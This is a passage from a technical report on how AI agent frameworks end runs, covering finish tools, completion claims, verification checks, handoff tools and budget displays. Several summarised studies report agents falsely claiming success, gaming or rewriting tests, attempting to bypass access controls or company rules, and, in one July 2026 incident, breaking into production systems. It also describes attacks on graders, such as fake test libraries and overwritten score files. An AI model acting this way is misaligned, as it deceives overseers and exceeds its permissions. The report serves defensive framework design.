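A dedicated finish tool makes an accidental finish less likely, because the model has to call it by name. Smolagents has `final_answer`, Google ADK has `finish_task` and OpenHands has `finish`. The risk is that the model never calls the tool. OpenHands also ends a run when the model replies without a tool call, and Wang and colleagues found that it records such a run as `FINISHED`, the status for a completed task. An agent that stops calling tools halfway through a task therefore gets this status rather than `STUCK`, which is for agents that can't proceed. A developer who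 counts `FINISHED` runs as successes will count too many.

A text marker is an agreed phrase that the framework searches for in the model's output. The framework CAMEL looks for `CAMEL_TASK_DONE`. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani, 2026) shows a short script that keeps restarting a coding agent until its output contains the word COMPLETE between two tags. A plain text search matches the marker even when the agent only mentions it, so an agent that writes "I will output CAMEL_TASK_DONE once the tests pass" ends its run immediately. Formatting can also prevent the framework from recognizing a marker. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, models had to end each message with a tag. GPT-6 Astra wrapped all 1,091 of its messages in JSON, a format for structured data, and a strict parser rejected every tag.

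Some developers require output of a particular type, such as a record with a refund amount and a reason. In OpenAI's SDK, a reply then ends the run only if it has that type and contains no tool call, so a missing field can keep an agent from finishing even when it has done all the work. According to jc-aiwiki, a site with notes on Anthropic's documentation, the Claude Agent SDK has a separate end reason for this, `error_max_structured_output_retries`. Requiring a type doesn't prevent false answers, because a record that sets `tests_passed` to true is valid whether or not the agent ran the tests.

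Wang and colleagues compared two of these forms on short simulated tasks with two actions each, using eight models and 576 runs per form. In the first set-up, the framework ended the run if any message to the user lacked a required marker. Agents completed 40.8% of the tasks. Leaving out the marker ended 22.7% of runs, far more than the 1.6% that ended on a false claim of completion. In the second set-up, the framework looked only for tool calls. Agents completed 53.8% of the tasks, but 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted. The marker runs also had extra instructions about reporting, which may explain part of the 13-point difference in completion.

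### Who decides in 17 frameworks

In August and September 2026, Wang and colleagues surveyed how 17 widely used frameworks determine whether to continue a run. In 13 of them, a normal run ends when the model signals that it is finished.

| What ends a normal run | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| A reply without a tool call | OpenAI Agents SDK, Claude Agent SDK, LangChain, LangGraph's ready-made agent, Vercel AI SDK, Agno |
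| A dedicated tool | smolagents, Google ADK, AutoGPT Classic |
| A text marker | CAMEL, AutoGen |
| A model signal whose form the documentation doesn't specify | MetaGPT, Mastra |
| The framework's own logic | LlamaIndex Workflows, Dify, Semantic Kernel |
| Not documented | CrewAI |

In LlamaIndex Workflows, the run stops when the developer's code returns a `StopEvent`. The developer has to write that condition for each task, which may be why most frameworks leave the decision to the model. Wang and colleagues chose the 17 frameworks to cover the main products rather than at random, so 13 of 17 is not an estimate for all frameworks. Several frameworks also combine the model's signal with a cap.

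### Stopping with work left

*NL2Repo-Bench* (2025) shows how agents ended long runs in December 2025. Each agent had to build a complete Python library from an empty folder and a specification of about 19,000 tokens, with no limit on turns. The original library's tests then checked the result. The table covers three models on 104 tasks, all run in OpenHands.

| Model | Called `finish` within 100 turns | Never called `finish` | Average turns | Tests passed |
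|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.0% | 46.2% | 70 | 13.8% |
| GPT-5 | 13.4% | 84.5% | 78 | 21.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 1.9% | 181 | 37.0% |

GPT-5 tended to set up part of the library and then ask whether it should proceed, although nobody was there to answer. Qwen3-Thinking was more likely to declare the library complete. Its low test score suggests that most of its libraries were unfinished, though ending a run within 100 turns doesn't by itself prove that.

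Nearly a year later, much stronger models still stopped early on much harder work. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine models on 69 programming tasks. Each task is a series of 5 to 15 requests on the same code, such as moving an interpreter from one version of the Lua language to the next. The agent has two to four hours for each request, and a separate program then grades the code, mostly with hidden tests. The paper calls each request a step, but in this report's terms it is a whole run.

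The agents failed 65% of the requests, and only 12% of the failed runs lasted until the final five minutes of their time budget. To find out why the others stopped, Zeng and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 sort a sample of 2,157 final reports without telling it which model wrote each one or whether the code passed.

| Final report in failed runs | Share |
|---|---|
| Reports completion and names no gap | 52% |
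| Names a failing check or missing feature, but stops anyway | 26% |
| Gives the time budget as a reason for stopping | 3% |
| No final report | 19% |

The agents that named a gap had a median of 66 minutes left, so most of them could have continued. More time may not have helped, though, because runs that passed lasted about as long as runs that failed for the same model and request.

An agent's report that it had finished was weak evidence that it had succeeded. Out of every 100 requests, agents failed 65, and in about 34 of those they reported completion without mentioning anything left undone. They made the same kind of report in about 26 of the 35 requests they passed. So 34 of 60 such reports, or 57%, were wrong, compared with a failure rate of 65% for all requests. Some models' reports were more reliable than others. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 43% of its requests, but only 26% of those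 it reported as complete. For Grok 4.7 the two figures were 86% and 82%, so its reports were almost no evidence of success.

The 52% overstates how much reason some of these agents had to doubt their work. About a fifth of the requests were to make a library faster, and the code had to beat the speedup of a reference solution. In 88% of the failures on those requests, the code was correct but too slow. An agent that made a function three times faster could reasonably report success and still fail because the reference solution made it four times faster.

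### What a claim of success is worth

When any reply without a tool call ends the run, the ending doesn't show whether the agent thinks it has succeeded or has given up. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separated the two. Its agents controlled a simulated two-armed robot and ended an attempt by calling `done` with a `success_claim` field set to true or false. A hidden program checked the final positions of the objects or, in a few tasks, whether a required event had happened. The table shows what three agents, with 75 attempts each, claimed after the attempts that failed.

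| Agent | Failed attempts | Admitted failure | Claimed success | No claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex CLI | 20 | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 in the benchmark's own framework | 38 | 37% | 34% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 41 | 29% | 27% | 44% |

Every attempt without a claim ended at a limit on tool calls or simulated time. These cut-offs make the agents look more honest than they were. Among failed attempts in which the agent made a claim, GPT-6 Astra wrongly claimed success in 3 of 17, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 13 of 27 and 11 of 23. Claude Opus 5 also completed four tasks across the two frameworks but reached a limit before it could say so, and a developer who looked only at the claims would have missed these successes.

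A final message may also contain smaller false statements. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Of a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved.

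In many of those cases, the agent had done real work before reporting success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the main repository, but the pull request the user wanted to update took its code from a contributor's separate copy. Another agent tested a plugin with a simulated client and said it should now start normally, but it still hung when the user tried it. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to resolve such a claim.

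### Reporting progress during a run

If a framework lets the model decide when to stop, the model must also recognise when work remains. Wang and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, in which an agent helps a simulated telecom customer. They told the agent to end each message with a tag for the current stage of the task. They determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation so far in a fresh copy of the environment.

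| Model | Correct while the task was partly done | Correct after the task was complete |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, after removing the JSON | 100% | 48.1% |

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 made most of their mistakes in the middle of a task. Most of their wrong tags named a stage they had already passed, such as being ready to act, though some declared the task complete too soon. The three newer models in the table were less accurate at the end, where they often reported finished tasks as unfinished. This may be partly reasonable caution. Excluding tasks the agent had to hand over to a person, GPT-6 Astra never reported completion before the customer indicated that the problem was solved. A framework that waited for its "completed" tag would run longer than necessary.

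A model can also report completion for reasons unrelated to its progress. In another test, Wang and colleagues removed the tool needed for the remaining action and told the model that a different system would handle it. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4%. The models may have meant that they had nothing left to do, but a single "completed" value can't distinguish that from a finished task. This is one reason to give an agent a separate way to end a run as blocked.

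### Working on after the code is correct

Cim and colleagues measured how long coding agents continue after solving a task. A program between the agent and the model saved the code after every step. Once the run was over, they tested each distinct version with the benchmark's own tests, which the agent never saw. If *F* is the first step after which the code passes and *S* is the last step of the run, then:

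```
termination lag  = S − F
share of the run = (S − F) / S
```

Suppose an agent makes the correct fix at step 10, then spends 40 steps rerunning tests, reading the code that uses its fix and reviewing its changes before stopping at step 50. Its lag is 40 steps, or 80% of the run. An agent that submitted the same fix at step 10 would have no lag, but a benchmark that grades only the final code would give both agents the same score.

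The main experiments tested two models on two benchmarks of real software issues, one in Python and one in nine languages. The table gives medians over the solved runs, so the difference between two columns isn't exactly the median difference.

| Model and benchmark | First correct step | Last step | Lag | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Verified | 30 | 48 | 16 | 35% |
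| Qwen3-Coder, SWE-bench Multilingual | 34 | 54 | 18 | 37% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Verified | 38 | 95 | 57 | 60% |
| Laguna-XS.2, SWE-bench Multilingual | 50 | 108 | 56 | 54% |

Commercial models behaved similarly on SWE-bench Verified. The median share was 54% for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 36% for GPT-6 Luna.

With the message sizes from the earlier cost example, the last 16 steps of a 48-step run use 52% of its input tokens. Later edits can also break correct code, and the agent submitted the broken version in 1% to 8% of the runs that had reached correct code, depending on the model and benchmark.

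### Why the late steps are hard to remove

After the first correct version, agents spent 48% to 63% of their steps on checking and another 15% to 29% on reading files and searching the code. Some of that work is necessary, because an agent without the hidden tests can't tell at step 30 whether its fix is right.

Ending every run after its first change to the source code would remove most of the lag, but the agents would solve fewer tasks. Among the runs that reached correct code, the first change was already correct in 82% for Qwen3-Coder on SWE-bench Verified and in 48% for Laguna-XS.2 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Based on Cim and colleagues' figures, this rule would have cut the share of solved tasks from 43.8% to about 36% for Qwen3-Coder and from 48% to about 25% for Laguna-XS.2. By comparison, continuing to work after a correct fix ruined it in at most 8% of the runs that had one.

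In *Multi-step SWE*, the agents that stopped too soon had checked their work, but often with the wrong checks. Many stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed. In a task on web page layout, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but got the sizes of floating elements wrong. The public tests had two cases of that kind and the hidden tests had 22. An agent's own tests can be worse, because they repeat any misreading of the specification. Qwen 3.8 Max reversed the arguments of an email command to match its own test, although the official standard was in its workspace.

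Successful runs more often compared the code with something independent. On a task about TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, Claude Opus 5.5 built a standard conformance test program from a package on the machine and fixed the bugs it revealed. Gemini 4 Argon tested its code only against one existing implementation and failed the task. The main difference between these runs was how good the checks were, so telling an agent to check more or less doesn't address it. Repeating a weak test, even twenty times, doesn't justify stopping early as one good comparison can.

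### Checking the work before accepting the finish

A framework can treat the finish action as a request and examine the work before it ends the run. In the pseudocode loop, the line that returns "finished" becomes:

```
if reply is a finish action:
    result = check(work)
    if result is a pass:    return "finished"
    rejections = rejections + 1
    if rejections == 3:     return "finish rejected"
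    add result to messages
```

The count of rejections matters because some checks, such as a test that depends on a broken server, can never pass.

The check can be a test that the framework runs itself. Osmani recommends running tests, type checks and other automatic code checks after each small task, and saving the changes only if they pass. Wang and colleagues tried a similar check in their two-action tasks. The framework read the task's actual state and prompted the agent to continue if work remained. Agents then completed 81.1% of the tasks, compared with 53.8% when a reply without a tool call could end the run.

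That gain depended on a message that told the agent the task was incomplete and allowed it to use default values for missing information. Without that permission, the success rate was only 40.8%. Knowing that work remains doesn't help an agent that lacks information it needs to continue. Defaults may be acceptable for a meeting time, but not for the amount of a refund.

Passing tests don't show that the work is finished if they don't cover the requirement. The 225 tests in Yang and colleagues' example passed even though the code had gone to the wrong repository, because they didn't check where it went. A check can also examine the wrong thing. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that reported a new version as "deployed and healthy" because the service was running, but it was still running the old version.

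An agent may also be able to change the test. Zeng and colleagues attacked early versions of their own grading programs to find such weaknesses. In one attack, a background process overwrote the score file. In another, a fake copy of a test library reported every test as passing. They now grade a copy of the code in a separate container, rebuild the program from its source, and run it without permission to write the score. A developer who uses tests to control the finish action needs similar protection, which at a minimum means keeping the tests where the agent's tools can't edit them.

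For the many tasks that have no ready-made test, a framework can ask the agent to audit its own work. Letta's *Goal mode (autonomous work)* describes a mode in which the framework keeps prompting a coding agent until it marks its goal complete, or until the user or an optional token budget stops it. The framework tells the agent that, before marking the goal complete, it must list the concrete results the goal requires and verify each against files, command output, tests or other current evidence. Letta warns that this works poorly for a goal such as "Make the code better", where the agent may spend without limit or stop on weak evidence.

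An audit can fail because the same model carries it out. In *Multi-step SWE*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program output "not a number" where the documentation required zero. It accepted the result because the inherited code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left. Repeating a question may not help. When Wang and colleagues asked models again about a task's stage after they had wrongly answered "completed", all 820 answers were still "completed". Letta's audit is more promising than a repeated question because it has the agent check the evidence again, but the agent still has to interpret that evidence correctly.

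A second model can judge explanations it did not write. Yang and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra as a judge on 2,356 claims from 409 work reports, giving it the record of each run up to the report. When asked only to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of them. Their method, FaithDetector, also told the judge which kinds of error to look for, such as results from the wrong version of a program. It caught 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

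Even FaithDetector would sometimes reject good work, since it flagged about 2% of the faithful claims. If these errors are independent, it would wrongly flag roughly 13% of reports with six claims, all faithful. Each false alarm sends the agent back for more steps, in which it might break correct code. Judges can also be too lenient, and Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which confident closing language swayed them. A judge should therefore see the tool results as well as the agent's summary.

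An agent can also report honestly that its work is unfinished. If it writes "Three tests still fail" and that is true, FaithDetector would not flag the report. About a quarter of the failed runs in *Multi-step SWE* ended with a report that acknowledged a gap like this. To control the finish action, a judge needs the original requirements and the current files, and it has to decide whether the work meets those requirements.

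## Giving the agent a way to stop without finishing

A check on the finish action can send an agent back to work, but more work doesn't help if the agent lacks a password or permission to edit a file. If the framework accepts only finished work, the agent can either continue until it reaches the cap or falsely claim success. A separate stop action lets it end the run and report that it is blocked and needs help.

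### Marking the step at which an agent knows enough

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how long coding agents persist after meeting an obstacle. Their benchmark, ImpasseBench, has 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects. They introduced one of twelve faults into each task's environment and gave the agent 80 steps.

| Type of fault | Number | Example | Appropriate response |
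|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent barrier | 6 | the source files are read-only | check permitted ways to recover, then ask for help |
| Limit on testing | 3 | the test files are unreadable | save the repair and report it as unverified |
| Temporary fault | 2 | two calls fail, then the connection recovers | try again |
| Task mismatch | 1 | the reported bug is already absent | report the mismatch |

For faults that aren't temporary, a program marks the step at which the tool results contain enough evidence of the problem. One error is rarely enough. After a refused edit, for example, the agent must also see that the file belongs to an administrator, or be refused when it tries to change the permissions. A lost connection requires three failures in a row, because the temporary version clears after two. The agent never sees these rules, which let the researchers distinguish persisting too long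 from giving up before trying to recover.

Across eight models, agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs with a persistent barrier, after 7.5 steps on average. A third of the runs still continued to the 80-step limit.

### What a handoff tool changed

Chen and colleagues ran each combination of model, task and fault twice. In the second run, the agent had an extra tool, `escalate_to_human`, and instructions to use it for persistent faults that it couldn't fix. Calling it ended the run and filed a ticket for a person. The table covers 4,271 pairs of runs with persistent barriers in which the agent found enough evidence both times.

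| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average step with enough evidence | 7.51 | 7.52 |
| Average tool calls after that step | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs the agent ended within ten steps of it | 20.3% | 45.7% |
| Runs ending at the limit | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Runs with an unsafe request after the evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

With the tool, agents acted on evidence of the barriers more often, but they didn't discover the barriers any sooner. They still made 17.5 more calls on average before the run ended. In one task with a write-protected folder, Gemini 3.5 Flash had enough evidence at step 12 but didn't hand the task over until step 43.

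The effect varied widely between models. The next table includes all runs with persistent barriers, 543 per model in each setting.

| Model | At the limit without the tool | At the limit with the tool | Runs with a ticket | Tickets with enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0% | 0% | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 90.8% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 93.7% | 69.0% |
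| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 82.0% | 76.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 82.0% | 52.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 68.9% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 49.4% | 72.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0% | 19.7% | 86.9% |

### The tool or its instructions

In both settings, the agents could already stop honestly by calling `task_complete` with `verified=false` and explaining why they couldn't test their work. About half of the runs without the handoff tool ended this way, but the share was 96.5% for Qwen3-Coder 30B and 3.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku may not have treated a tool called `task_complete` as suitable for a task it couldn't complete. The handoff tool made clear that stopping without finishing was acceptable. Because Chen and colleagues added the tool and its instructions together, their results can't separate the effects of the two.

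Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested a reporting tool and a written policy against gaming the tests, separately and together. Eight models worked on nine programming problems with faulty tests. They gamed the tests, either by writing in the expected answers or by changing the test files, 23.6% of the time with neither measure, 15.0% with the tool, 9.7% with the policy, and 5.3% with both. Models given the tool were also told that reporting a problem was "always preferable to gaming the tests", so even the tool-only result includes some guidance. Nine problems are too few to show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

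The agents in Gomez's study could always have reported a faulty test in their answers. They raised a concern in their visible reasoning or code comments in 44.3% of runs, but did so in their answers in only 11.8%. Agents that used the reporting tool almost never gamed the tests as well, and the combined measures didn't reduce the share of problems solved.

Telling an agent to stop may have little effect if the framework gives it no action that ends the run. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for real programming tasks so that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents to stop and explain any flawed test, but the framework kept returning failed submissions for another attempt. GPT-5 gamed the tests in 54% of tasks and o3 in 49%. When agents could end the run immediately by submitting the phrase `flag_for_human_intervention`, GPT-5's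 rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%, though the option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

### Fewer unsafe workarounds

The unsafe requests in ImpasseBench were attempts to get around access controls or to make tests pass without repairing the code. Chen and colleagues counted these requests even when the system refused them. When barriers were persistent, every unsafe request they detected came after the agent had enough evidence that it needed help.

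With the handoff tool, the number of runs with an unsafe request fell by 83%, from 166 to 29. Gemini 3.5 Flash accounted for about 60% of the 166 and for 24 of the 29. Shorter runs explain at least part of the fall, since agents had less time to try something unsafe. Calls after the evidence fell by less, 55%, but shorter runs could still explain the whole difference if agents turn to unsafe methods only after dozens of failures. In that case, the tool would still be useful, but it wouldn't have made the agents choose more carefully at any given step.

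Impossible tasks also contributed to a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Some of their tasks were impossible as configured, and the agents looked for workarounds instead of reporting the defects. According to Gomez, OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" among four patterns that contributed to the incident.

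### Quitting a risky task

An agent may also need to stop when it could continue but doing so might cause harm. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models in 144 simulated scenarios with incomplete instructions. In one, the user asked the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contained two addresses. Without an option to quit, the agent sent the Bitcoin to the first one.

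Telling agents they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Explicit rules on when they must quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered the average helpfulness score by only 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet gained 1.2 points on safety and quit 72% of its tasks. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the explicit rules, and its safety score fell slightly.

Helpfulness fell only slightly on average, but some drops were larger. GPT-4o's score, for example, fell from 1.16 to 0.85. The study used only risky scenarios, so it couldn't show how often the same rules would make an agent abandon a safe task. A language model simulated the tools and scored the results. There appears to be no direct replication, although the later coding studies also found that agents behaved better when they had a legitimate way to stop.

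*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for both kinds of mistake with 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has one task the agent should complete and a version with a single change that makes it wrong to complete, so an agent that always stops gets no pairs right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents stopped too late. An agent could cancel a flight, for example, before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other. A stop tool can't undo the cancellation, so agents need to check for such problems before their first irreversible action.

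### Unused exits, early exits and incomplete tickets

Qwen3-Coder 30B filed a ticket in only 19.7% of the ImpasseBench runs with persistent barriers. It usually ended by marking its work unverified instead, which was honest but didn't ask anyone to remove the barrier. The type of barrier mattered too. When a required software package was missing, all eight models together filed only two tickets in 264 runs. Some tried to build a substitute.

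Other agents used the tool too readily. In ten runs, nine by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by Kimi K2.5, the agent handed over a task because of a connection fault that cleared after two failed calls. The agent had repaired no code in any of these runs, and the first failure in each came from the file editor. In 14 other runs, the same two models continued after the same kind of failure and always produced a repair. Eight of those repairs passed the hidden tests. Terra's overall success rate on tasks with temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7% with the tool, but the drop was not statistically significant.

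The tickets were often incomplete. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Terra rate 3,149 of them without telling it which model wrote each one. It rated 74.1% as having enough information for a person to take over. Nearly all described the barrier, the help needed and the condition for resuming. But 35.7% gave an incomplete account of the agent's progress, such as which edits it had saved and whether it had tested them. Nobody compared these ratings with human judgments, and Terra gave its own tickets the highest score.

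### When the agent doesn't use the exit

For models that rarely ask for help, the framework can point out evidence that they need it. Chen and colleagues built a monitor that checks tool results as they arrive for patterns, such as a refused edit and a refused permission change on the same file. It then adds a message that lists the evidence, prompts the agent to consider what work remains, and supplies a partly completed ticket, but it leaves the decision about what to do to the agent.

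They tested the monitor with Qwen3-Coder 30B on 102 new tasks, each with five different persistent barriers. If the agent asked for help, a script removed the barrier and the agent continued with its remaining steps. With the monitor, the agent asked for help in 42.5% of runs, up from 16.3%, and solved 21.8% of tasks, up from 7.6%. About half of the runs that received help ended in a solution with or without the monitor, so the gain came mainly from asking more often.

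More than half of the additional solutions came from one barrier, write-protected source files, where the number solved rose from 2 to 43 out of 102. The monitor gave no reminders about lost connections, because a few failures don't show whether a fault is permanent. On tasks with no barrier, the success rate was 49.0% with the monitor and 50.3% without it. This result was too uncertain to meet the researchers' standard for showing no harm, but the monitor sent no reminders in those runs, so it probably didn't cause the difference.

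A framework can also force an agent to stop searching and answer. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents a search tool that returned irrelevant text. The agents whose judgments they recorded called the results useless 97% to 100% of the time, yet most continued searching. After five useless results in a row, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose to answer only one of 284 questions. When the framework made it answer at that point, it got 114 right from memory.

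Telling the agent in the prompt to stop after five useless results worked only partly. The agent consistently stopped in line with the evidence only when the framework removed every action except `finish` after the fifth useless result. A coding framework could also remove every tool except the stop tool, but a mistaken rule would then end runs that could have recovered.

### Prompts that discourage stopping

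A general instruction to keep working can undermine a stop tool. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models office tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule in a company document. One task was a payment that still needed a second signature. The agent could always stop and report, but no one was available to approve an exception.

Agents broke the rule in 32.2% of runs without added pressure to finish. The rate rose to 43.6% when the researchers told them not to leave the task unfinished and had the framework remind them to continue, up to six times, if they stopped. In half of the cases where an agent broke the rule only under pressure, it did so before the framework had sent any reminder, so the initial instructions alone can cause violations.

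The same team's *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) found a larger increase, from 29.2% to 58.3%, for four models on three computer operations tasks. For the three open models, the rate under pressure was 68.8%, compared with 41.7% when a simulated user asked the agent to justify its last action before continuing and 65.3% when the user only expressed trust.

A framework that checks finished work should therefore handle the stop action separately. If it responds to every stop by telling the agent to complete the task, it recreates the pressure in these experiments. It can check the ticket for a temporary fault or an untried recovery step, but it should accept a justified stop even when the task's tests still fail.

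### What to put in a stop tool

The description should tell the agent when to stop, what to try first, and that stopping is acceptable. For example:

```
hand_off_to_person

An agent should stop without finishing when it needs access, information or approval that it can't obtain itself, or when every next action available to it might cause serious harm.

Before stopping without finishing, an agent should retry errors that may be temporary, use safe actions to gather missing information, and finish any useful work that is still possible. It should check for problems before taking an action it can't undo, and it should not bypass a restriction or weaken a test.

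An unfinished task is an acceptable result. Calling this tool ends the run.
```

The advice about safe actions follows Bonagiri and colleagues' explicit rules, which told agents not to quit if they could safely learn more first. The advice about retries addresses the ten mistaken handoffs in ImpasseBench.

The ticket should let someone continue without reading the whole run. ImpasseBench's form had seven fields, but none was specifically for progress, which may explain why agents often left it out. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for work shared between people and agents, includes the current status, next action, blockers and policy constraints in a handoff. The table applies similar fields to the earlier broken kettle example, assuming the refund needs a manager's approval.

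| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Category | missing approval |
| Blocker and exact error | the payment system refused the refund: "manager approval required" |
| Evidence and attempts | the returns policy confirms the rule; no permitted alternative found |
| Work completed, including side effects | order and delivery checked; no money sent |
| Work remaining | pay the refund and tell the customer |
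| Verification | delivery confirmed; damage not independently checked |
| Help requested | a manager's decision on this refund |
| Condition for resuming | the payment system shows the refund as approved |

The framework can fill in some of the ticket from its own records, including error messages, attempted commands and changed files. That leaves less for the agent to omit or misreport. If a field is still missing, the framework can ask for it once and then accept the incomplete ticket, because repeated rejections would prevent the agent from ending the run. The framework should record the end reason as "blocked", so that nobody counts the run as finished and the ticket reaches someone who can help.

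## Telling the agent how much budget remains

An agent whose task would take 60 steps but whose cap is 40 can adapt only if it knows about the cap. It might then write a shorter report or repair the most important fault first. If it doesn't know, the framework may end the run while the agent is still gathering material.

The developer can hide the limit, state it once in the instructions, or show a running balance, which is a count of the remaining budget that the framework adds at every step. A hidden limit doesn't change the agent's behaviour, so its effect is easier to predict. A limit stated only at the start lets the agent plan, but the agent has to keep its own count and may get it wrong. A running balance removes that problem but adds a few dozen tokens per step. If the framework puts the balance at the end of the message list, the earlier text stays the same and prompt caching still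 works. The framework still needs a hard limit in all three cases.

### Planning for a known deadline

Computer scientists studied this choice long before language models. *Composing Real-Time Systems* (Russell and Zilberstein, 1991) distinguished contract algorithms from interruptible ones. A contract algorithm must know its running time in advance, and may have nothing to return if it stops early. An interruptible algorithm always has a usable answer, and the answer improves the longer the algorithm runs.

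An agent that plans 25 steps of research followed by 15 of writing works like a contract algorithm, because if the run stops at step 25, it has notes but no report. If it instead writes a one-page draft by step 5 and keeps improving it, it works more like an interruptible algorithm and is better able to handle a limit it wasn't told about.

Russell and Zilberstein showed how to turn any contract algorithm into an interruptible one. The program runs it with a budget of 1, starts again with a budget of 2, then 4, 8 and so on, and always keeps the result of the last completed run. The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run finishes:

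```
run with budget 2^k ends at:   1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^k = 2^(k+1) − 1
next run would end at:         2^(k+2) − 1
worst case:                    (2^(k+2) − 1) / 2^k  <  4
```

If the unit is a minute, the 16-minute run ends at minute 31 and the 32-minute run at minute 63. If the algorithm is interrupted just before minute 63, only the result of the 16-minute run is available. With a known deadline, it could have spent the 63 minutes on a single run, slightly less than four times as long as the 16-minute run. The interruptible version therefore needs at most four times as long to reach the same quality, provided that a longer budget never gives a worse result and that at least the shortest run has finished.

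Doubling is the best fixed multiplier. If each budget is *r* times the previous one, the worst case approaches *r*²/(*r* − 1), which is 4 for *r* = 2 and 4.5 for *r* = 1.5 or *r* = 3.

This construction fails when runs have side effects, because it assumes the program can repeat or abandon a run without consequences. An agent that issues a refund would issue it again in every run that reached that step. If the fifth run were interrupted, the program would still have the fourth run's result, but the files and accounts would reflect a half-finished fifth run.

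A coding agent can avoid this by working in a fresh copy of the project each time, with the framework applying only the chosen edits at the end. The framework would still have to test those edits, since a longer run may not produce better code. Each restart would also repeat the agent's exploration, which is why restarting was a poor choice in Srinivasan and colleagues' logs. For most agents, it is more practical to state the limit and have the agent produce something usable early.

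### A balance after every tool result

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested a running balance on agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and opening pages. Their Budget Tracker first gives the agent advice on using its tools at different budget levels. After each tool result, it adds a status block along these lines:

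```
Search budget used: 14, search budget remaining: 86
Browse budget used: 2, browse budget remaining: 98
Make the best use of the available resources.
```

The agents could make up to 100 searches and open up to 100 pages per question. The tracker raised the share of correct answers by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points in all nine comparisons, which covered three models on three sets of questions. Claude Sonnet 4's score, for example, rose from 12.2% to 14.0% on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. Each figure is an average of three runs. Some gains are no larger than the variation between runs, but nine gains out of nine would be unlikely by chance.

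Without the tracker, the agents gave up with most of their budget unused. The table shows results for Gemini 2.5 Pro under different limits, each applied separately to searches and pages.

| Set-up | Limit per tool | Searches used | Cost per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tracker | 10 | 7.9 | 5.2¢ | 10.3% |
| No tracker | 30 | 13.8 | 8.0¢ | 10.5% |
| No tracker | 100 | 14.2 | 9.9¢ | 12.6% |
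| Budget Tracker | 10 | 8.5 | 6.8¢ | 12.8% |

Raising the limit from 10 to 100 without the tracker cost 4.7 cents more per question and raised accuracy by 2.3 points, or about $2 for each additional correct answer. Adding the tracker at a limit of 10 cost 1.6 cents more per question and raised accuracy by 2.5 points, or about 64 cents for each additional correct answer. The tracker saved money only compared with the higher limit. At the same limit, the agent with the tracker searched more, opened more pages and spent more.

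The tracker combines the remaining budget with advice and encouragement, so these results don't show how much the number itself helped. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* found that telling coding agents their token cap didn't help. Showing agents their remaining budget may therefore be useful mainly when they are stopping far below their limit, as these search agents were.

The framework can also base decisions on the remaining budget. BATS, a larger system by Liu and colleagues, checks each proposed answer and then, taking the remaining budget into account, accepts the answer, continues the search or switches to another approach. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, BATS got 18.7% of BrowseComp questions right when it stopped at the first answer that passed the check. When it spent the rest of its budget on new attempts, it got 24.6% right.

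### Several tasks on one budget

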